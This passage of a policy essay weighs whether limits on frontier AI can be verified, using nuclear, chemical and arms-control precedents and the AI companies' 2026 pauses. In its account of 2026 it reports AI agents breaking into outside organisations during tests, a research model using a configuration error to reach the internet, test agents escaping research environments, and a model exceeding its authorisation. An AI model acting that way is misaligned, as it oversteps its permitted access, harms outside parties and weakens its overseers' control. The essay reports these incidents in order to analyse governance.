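Checking how people use existing models would be harder still. An inspector might confirm that a data centre was running only an old model without knowing that the model was designing a better one. Scher and colleagues considered this problem manageable in August 2025, because existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the design of new ones substantially. That judgement already looks dated, because in September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but it suggests that inspectors may soon have to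 monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained.

### Research leaves few traces

A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and carry it abroad in her head, so the draft treaty provides for monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that a few hundred of them are critical. Officials could interview these researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in organisations that do similar work. Whistleblowers would get asylum for themselves and their families, and a confidentiality agreement could not stop them from reporting a violation. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

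These measures might expose a large programme, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop an alternative kind of AI without being noticed. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field.

Two things make secret research easier to limit. Researchers currently need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, so controls on chips slow them down. A new method also matters only if somebody uses it, and inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would know that forbidden research had taken place. But a secret laboratory would avoid monitored data centres, and Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to rule out such laboratories everywhere would be "extremely scary in itself".

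### What nuclear and chemical inspectors achieved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar to what an AI inspectorate would do. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. But its routine checks can miss secret work, as they did in Iran. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002, and the agency's inspectors confirmed violations afterwards. Biopreparat also came to light through people rather than routine checks. Inspectors were useful in Iran once they knew where to look. They verified that Iran was complying with the limits it accepted in a 2015 deal, and it went on complying for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018.

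The deal therefore collapsed for political reasons even though its verification worked. The same happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Chemical inspectors have broad rights on paper. One member can demand an inspection of another, and blocking it takes a three-quarters vote of a 41-member council, as Wasil and colleagues explain. No member is known to have demanded such an inspection. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Other members suspended its treaty rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. Neither the chemical weapons inspectorate nor the IAEA can punish a violator itself.

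The draft AI treaty's inspection rules are weaker than the chemical treaty's. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after every member of the Executive Council had agreed. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious, but suspicion is a poor basis for deciding whether to abandon a treaty. A rule barring the accused government from voting would fix this, though both governments might refuse to sign a treaty that included it.

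### Chips and fissile material

Nuclear inspectors mainly track fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode. It is very difficult to produce, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, so inspectors don't have to judge a government's intentions. Tracking advanced chips is an attractive way to check a limit on AI for the same reason. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that several base their proposals on this similarity.

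The likeness ends once a developer has trained a model. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy for almost nothing and run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Physics also fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs, and the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure. The number of chips needed for a given level of AI, by contrast, keeps falling as algorithms improve.

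AI chips are easier to control than plutonium in one way, because they typically have a working life of only a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands. If a government hid chips before an agreement, they would age, and good controls on new production would make them hard to replace.

Hatz also lists broader differences that critics raise: AI has uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the danger. She argues that the comparison can be useful even when it fails, because we learn something from finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect an AI inspectorate to match the IAEA's results.

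### When inspection reveals too much

Countries accepted inspectors in their nuclear plants but not in their space programmes. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 military technologies, traces the difference to two features of a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when the two look alike. The second is how deeply the armed forces and the economy depend on it, because an inspector who comes to check one use of a widely used technology will see many other things.

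A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" when it is deeply embedded and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more secrets than a government could accept. They found that arms control failed for almost every technology in this zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

The main example is the failed attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which they thought could attack satellites. The Americans said the Shuttle would never do so but could not find a way to prove it. They also suspected that Soviet satellites hid weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. Yet the two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles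 in 1987 and 1991, so distrust alone cannot explain the failure.

Nuclear plants also look alike whether they serve power stations or bombs, but they are isolated from the rest of the economy and the army. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets for the Soviet Union, but they raised no concerns about secrets outside the nuclear industry. West Germany eventually accepted inspection.

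AI in general seems to belong in the dead zone. The same model can write a company's software or help plan a cyberattack, and the same data centre may serve a bank and an intelligence agency. A compute cap avoids part of this difficulty because it forbids large training runs no matter who carries them out. Inspectors would have to tell training from other work, but they would not have to tell military projects from civilian ones. This is a narrower task, just as tracking plutonium is narrower than judging a country's intentions.

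The cap does not address the secrets inside the building. The draft treaty would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, but a rival would worry most about the sites where its access was most limited. Vaynman and Volpe classified technologies and deliberately set politics aside, so their pattern need not hold in every case. Still, it suggests that monitors able to confirm compliance without revealing anything else would help an AI agreement more than extra inspectors would.

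### Few actors, but rivals

AI depends on fewer organisations than almost any other dangerous technology has. One company makes the essential chip-printing machines and another makes most of the processors. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI own many of the largest clusters. About ten companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi in China. Between them, the US and Chinese governments have authority over all of these companies. By comparison, a great many laboratories around the world could grow anthrax.

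The number of actors that a limit on AI must bind grows with time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

Open-weight models spread capabilities much further. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. A gap remained in September 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad capability index. Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3, though a difference in points doesn't convert neatly into months. If the lag is between three months and a year, a dangerous ability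 that only one company has in January could be available to anyone with suitable hardware by the following January. A limit that began after that would have to bind far more people than ten companies and two governments.

A small number of actors also helps less when they are rivals. The biologists who paused in 1974 were colleagues who shared a funder, while the United States and China each fear that the other will gain a decisive lead. Carlsmith argues that rivalry does not necessarily prevent an agreement, and gives an invented example. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too. But if it is confident that the rival will go slowly, it does better to go slowly as well, because rushing would raise the risk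 from 10 per cent to 50.

In that situation, verification can change what a government wants to do, because each side only needs to be confident that the other is keeping to the limit. Verification would not restrain a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary, since he would see nothing to lose by rushing. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a leader could spoil the arrangement for everyone.

One hidden project might also be enough to defeat the purpose of a limit on AI. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, yet many people still consider the treaty a success because most countries have no bomb. Scher and colleagues write that superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right about the danger, an AI agreement would have to work better than the nuclear inspection system, the most elaborate in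 history. A secret project could not recruit openly, buy chips freely or learn from published research. But it might need only a few hundred people, far fewer than Biopreparat hid.

### Years or decades

Carlsmith thinks a pause could hold for a few years but probably not for decades, partly because the compute needed for a given ability may keep falling. If it keeps halving every eight months, a cheat with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match their paused models in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Both would take longer if the pause slowed research on algorithms.

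He also expects politics to weaken an agreement, since over several decades a new leader in one of the main countries may well withdraw. The members would also need a way to approve new models once they seemed safe, which would again risk exposing secrets. A national regulator can examine a company's methods without passing them to its competitors, but an international body would employ experts from rival countries, and the US government would assume that anything it showed them would reach the Chinese government. If China had a secret project, each American application for safety approval could help it.

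The first few years are also, in Carlsmith's view, the most valuable for safety research. Engineers could use them to build secure chip monitors, which do not exist today. If that took five years, a cheat with 1 per cent of the leaders' compute could, at the recent rate of progress, catch up before the monitors were ready.

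## Restraint by AI companies and governments in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own projects while their sales were growing quickly, although no treaty or inspector made AI companies stop work. These halts are the closest thing so far to a test of restraint on frontier AI itself.

### From a dropped promise to the first pauses

On 24 February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading companies are seldom far apart, so this condition removes most of the promise.

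The summer's halts followed accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

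OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

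### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one in July could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. That forecast is his own judgement, and nobody has tested it.

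Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

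Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a company's internal test. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

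Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company does have an interest in rules that preserve its lead. That interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

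Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes an Anthropic manager's explanation: "We called for pacing, not pausing."

### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and most tool-based testing and use of them. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

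The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival deciding whether to hold back too would have needed to know much sooner.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers would have had little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it. By the end of November OpenAI had assessed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated its capacity for self-improvement as high, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

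### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but does not require any company to stop anything. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

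A few days earlier, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes the accompanying channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

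Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. An unwritten understanding described by one side is a weaker commitment than even the Biological Weapons Convention. The incident channel may prove more useful. If a swarm of American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory, a prompt call could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack.

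### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei published a sequel eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

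Under a third measure, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will use it only for safety and security work and not to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He admits that his own company's wait is much shorter and calls its measures experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

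He would also have a public agency block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a compute cap but gives no figures. Unlike a compute cap, such a threshold would be hard to apply before training.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that companies must keep building smarter AI. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

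Perplexity would give companies a common measure, but it would miss gains from tools such as web browsers, which don't change a model's perplexity. OpenAI would therefore need the other evaluations it mentions.

### What the halts cost

Neither company has published how much its halts set it back. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

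Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to something else, and part of the news was already public. Freedom Bunker reports that in October Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month.

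The same commentary quotes a critic who suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. A company shows restraint only if it could have gone ahead, and few outsiders can know whether Anthropic was ready to start in November. Embedded evaluators could find out, but Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. In 2001, drug companies also worried about protecting their intellectual property from biological weapons inspectors.

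The table lists the year's main halts, including the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June.

| Who decided, and when | What stopped | How long | Known cost | Binding? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, June | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic then disabled both for everyone | 18 days | Lost use and sales; no figure | Yes | Yes, 30 June |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
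| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Not disclosed | No | Apparently, for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and most testing and use with tools | 11 days | Lost ground to rivals; no figure | No | Yes, 1 October |
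| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Not disclosed | No | Not known; OpenAI has since developed GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Part of any lead over rivals | No | Not as of early December |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Not disclosed | No | Not as of early December |
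| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | Slower research; no figure | No | Not as of early December |

A government imposed the only binding halt on this list, and it applied to access to finished models. No one outside the companies ordered a training run to stop.

### Why Washington and Beijing object

In September, Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that need watching, and opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it. He objects because he sees benefits in AI and fears losing a race. His administration still restricted Fable 5, so he evidently accepts controls on a particular model when he sees a security threat.

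The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to slow down and stay behind.

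Beijing was still open to talks, and called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Both governments seem willing to discuss accidents but not the speed of AI development. Neither Trump nor Xi has shown the fear of rushing that makes both rivals hold back in Carlsmith's example.

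Amodei also rejects a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might go ahead, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The question is useful because a treaty with good verification would address only the first of Amodei's reasons.

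Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar responded to the sequel by promoting his bill with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban and an urgent pause on advanced AI development and said neither could wait until 2027.

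### The argument over the nuclear treaty

Both sides of the treaty debate cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August, points out that four more states have acquired the bomb since governments ratified the treaty. It argues that American protection did far more than the treaty to keep allies such as South Korea from building their own. It adds that a pause on hacking tools would come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

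The count is slightly unfair, since historians generally think Israel had built its first bombs by 1967, before the treaty existed. Three or four new nuclear states is also a small number compared with the dozens of programmes Maas counted. The point about protection is stronger, because an ally under the American nuclear umbrella had a substitute for its own bomb. Washington could perhaps offer Japan or France something similar in AI, such as shared defences against cyberattack, but it has no comparable offer for China. The argument about hacking tools applies to a different policy, because a limit on future models would let governments keep their existing defensive tools.

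Miotti, writing in Persuasion, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that people also said nuclear cooperation was impossible, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then join other countries in using sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who tries to build it. But the governments that refrained from using nuclear weapons after 1945 had still built them. If the danger is that a superintelligence escapes its makers, they have to refrain from building it. The record on preventing nuclear weapons from being built is worse than the record on preventing their use, and sanctions did not stop North Korea from building them.

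Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former British minister, made a broader case before the September essay. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* calls for Britain to lead the way to an international agreement. He cites the 1987 nuclear missile treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. These show that rivals can sign ambitious agreements in tense times, but such agreements may not last. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Hunt also reports that Hassabis said in January he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

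### The nearest precedent

The events of 2026 most resemble the biologists' pause of 1974. In both cases, people raised the alarm about their own work, stopped part of it, improved containment and started again. AI employees and executives also asked the government for help, as Berg's committee had asked the NIH. OpenAI resumed training behind tighter network restrictions, which served a similar purpose to the airlocks and weakened bacteria of Asilomar.

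The biologists, however, all put off the same experiments at the same time. The AI companies stopped one by one, for different reasons, while others carried on. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The White House accord also has no penalty like the NIH's power to withdraw grants. AI is also harder to contain than a weakened strain of *E. coli*, which does not look for a way out of the laboratory. OpenAI's own test agents found several ways out.

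These halts still count against the claim that a company with large revenues will never stop valuable work, but they do not contradict Barnett and colleagues, who allow for delay. Most of the halts fall short of AI Impacts' standard, because the companies had their own interests to protect. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers, so the company had to think about lawsuits and worried customers. Anthropic's November delay comes closer to that standard because no accident forced it, though protecting a model from theft also protects the company's property.

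January will be a better test of restraint, because Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. If it did so while a rival released a stronger model, it would be giving up more than either company is known to have given up in 2026. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators' account to judge whether Anthropic had finished the work or started because it could not wait any longer.

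## What larger collections of cases show

A few well-known cases cannot show how often restraint works, because people who argue about AI tend to pick the ones that suit them. Scharre and Lamberth compiled a larger set, a table of attempts to control weapons from ancient Hindu law to a 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. Matthijs Maas has compiled another, which covers technologies of all kinds that people abandoned, delayed or never built.

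### Forty-four attempts to control weapons

Scharre and Lamberth's table has 44 rows. It comes from Scharre's earlier work on autonomous weapons and appears to follow no formal rule for choosing cases. A row counts as a success if states held back from developing, making, deploying or using the weapon, whether or not they had signed a treaty. The verdicts vary in wording but fall roughly into six groups:

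| Verdict | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Expanding bullets, weapons on the moon, blinding lasers |
| Generally successful, with exceptions | 9 | Biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the 1997 mine treaty |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 6 | Limits on navies from 1922, limits on missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarines, bombing of undefended cities |
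| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts with known outcomes, 25, or 61 per cent, mostly succeeded. This figure can't be read as the chance that states will restrain a dangerous weapon, because the table mostly leaves out weapons that nobody tried to control and talks that produced nothing. In 1932, for example, 31 countries met in Geneva to discuss limits on armies and failed to agree. Scharre and Lamberth describe the conference but don't include it in the table. They also call arms control the exception rather than the rule.

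The cases are not independent either. Eight of them concern poison, gas or germs, and the later bans built on the earlier ones. Some verdicts also look weaker now than they did in 2022. The case of American and Russian nuclear arsenals is marked successful, but it ends with New START, which has since expired. Five countries have also left the Mine Ban Treaty.

### What makes arms control work

Scharre and Lamberth explain the results with two conditions. First, states must want the limit, and they weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which can mean cruel wounds, dead civilians or a threat to political stability. Second, the limit must be feasible, which depends on how clear it is, whether armies can keep to it, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to agree. Military value matters most, and it seems to make little difference whether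 an agreement is legally binding.

States also hold back because they fear retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

Poison gas is an example of how a weapon's value can change. In 1899 European governments banned projectiles that spread gas. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters near Ypres and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain replied with gas a few months later. By the end of the war the armies had used 66 million gas shells, and gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

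In the Second World War, all the major powers had chemical weapons but hardly used them in battle, even while they bombed each other's cities. They had learned that gas would bring retaliation without winning the war. The economist Thomas Schelling added that "no gas" was a simple rule that enemies could settle on without negotiating, while allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much and where. Germany murdered people in gas chambers and Japan used gas against China, but neither used it on any significant scale against an enemy that could retaliate with gas.

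Governments agreed on rules that submarine crews could not follow. Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899. Other delegates voted the ban down, although many of them thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. Submarines therefore remained under the ordinary law of the sea, which required a warship to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew.

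German captains mostly obeyed the rules at first. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, and in 1917 Germany dropped all restrictions. Governments reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936. Germany began to relax them within weeks of the start of the Second World War, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. Simple bans have a better record than rules that allow some uses. Of the table's three rows for regulated use, two list failures and one lists mixed results. But a clear rule doesn't help if the states that matter won't accept it. When Britain proposed a complete ban in 1921, France and others refused because they wanted to keep their submarines or thought the problem was how navies used them.

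Developers could keep to a cap on training compute, but they would find it harder to keep a rule that AI agents must never break into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents did so in July without anyone ordering it. Accidents of this kind can destroy an agreement. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided deliberate attacks on each other's civilians. Then in August 1940 German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

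A compute cap is also a limit on quantity, and the table has three of those: on navies, on conventional forces in Europe, and on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. None is still in force, but the naval limits lasted 14 years and the nuclear limits more than 50, with gaps. That would be long enough for a pause, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want superintelligence never to be built.

### Maas's longer list

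Maas has described a working list of about 160 candidates, with his own subjective rating of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AI. He says that many still need much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay gives a selection, and the causes vary enormously:

- English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.
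- Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons.
- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never left the drawing board.
- The United States gave up a plan to protect its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit.
- In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

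Only some of these cases show the kind of restraint that matters for AI, where people hold back from something because it is dangerous. The sawmill investors were misinformed, and the officials in India were not trying to prevent a nuclear war. Maas includes such cases because he wants to find every point where a law or an institution might slow a technology down. That is a sensible way to look for policies, but it means the length of his list is a poor guide to how often such restraint happens.

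Maas is also cautious about AI. He names three features that seem to have helped when one country or institution held back alone: a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control of the work by a single institution, and public dislike of the idea. He considers all three weaker or absent in AI, and adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

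He wrote this in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first two features have since become even weaker, because AI companies sell a product at every stage and several are close to the frontier. The third has probably become stronger, since American voters now tell pollsters they oppose building superintelligence.

### Forgotten restraint and worthless inventions

Maas argues that lists like his understate restraint, because people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that collapsed more readily than the machines that nobody built. When historians do find an unbuilt machine, they may assume that it would never have worked and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could.

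But lists can also overstate restraint by including technologies that were hardly worth having. American engineers did put copper needles into orbit in 1963, but communications satellites soon did the job better. AI Impacts lists the "AI winters" among plausible cases it has not investigated. Funders gave up on AI research in those periods mainly because the results disappointed them, so the winters are doubtful examples of restraint. Some famous cases may hardly have happened. Sandberg warns that historians dispute the content and effect of China's bans on overseas trade, and that there is little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing.

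An invented example shows how much these errors can change the apparent rate of restraint. Suppose people wanted 100 technologies and gave up 20 of them, a true rate of 20 per cent. Historians know about all 80 that were built but only 5 of the 20 given up, so the rate appears to be 5 out of 85, or 6 per cent. If they also mistake 45 worthless projects for restraint, it appears to be 50 out of 130, or 38 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so neither side can claim that a fuller record would support its view.

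A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the weapons one defence ministry considered promising in a particular year, and track what happened to each one, but none of these collections was compiled that way.

Causes are also hard to separate. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to taste, because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But petrol cars could also travel farther and refuel in minutes, so taste may have had little to do with it. Human cloning was dangerous, unpopular and in little demand, which makes it hard to tell how much each factor mattered. With about a dozen well-documented cases and at least eight features that might explain them, several theories will fit equally well.

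### Did anyone want the things they gave up?

The most sceptical reading of these lists is that societies forgo only technologies they do not much want. There is a lot of evidence for this. Sandberg thinks the restriction on human cloning succeeded simply because demand is very low. Four of the 16 clear successes in the arms control table kept weapons out of Antarctica, outer space, the moon and the seabed, where armies had little use for them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable.

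Other cases are hard to fit to the claimed differences. Expanding bullets flatten inside the body, which makes them better at stopping a person and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Police forces choose them for those reasons, yet most armies have kept to a ban from 1899. Millions of households had CFCs in their refrigerators before countries phased them out, and German voters had working reactors when their country gave up nuclear power. Americans wanted to gamble online, but Sandberg reports that a 2006 law stopped banks and card companies from handling the payments. The law kept a large American market from growing, he reports, though some people got round it.

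The simple version of the hypothesis is therefore false. The cases fit a narrower version much better, namely that states seldom give up a large and lasting advantage over a rival that might keep it. Expanding bullets give an army only a small advantage, and CFCs and online gambling give it none. Many of the states that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes had dangerous rivals, but some could rely on American protection instead.

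Drago's objection about unfalsifiable claims applies even to the narrower version, so someone has to measure the demand separately, which is difficult.

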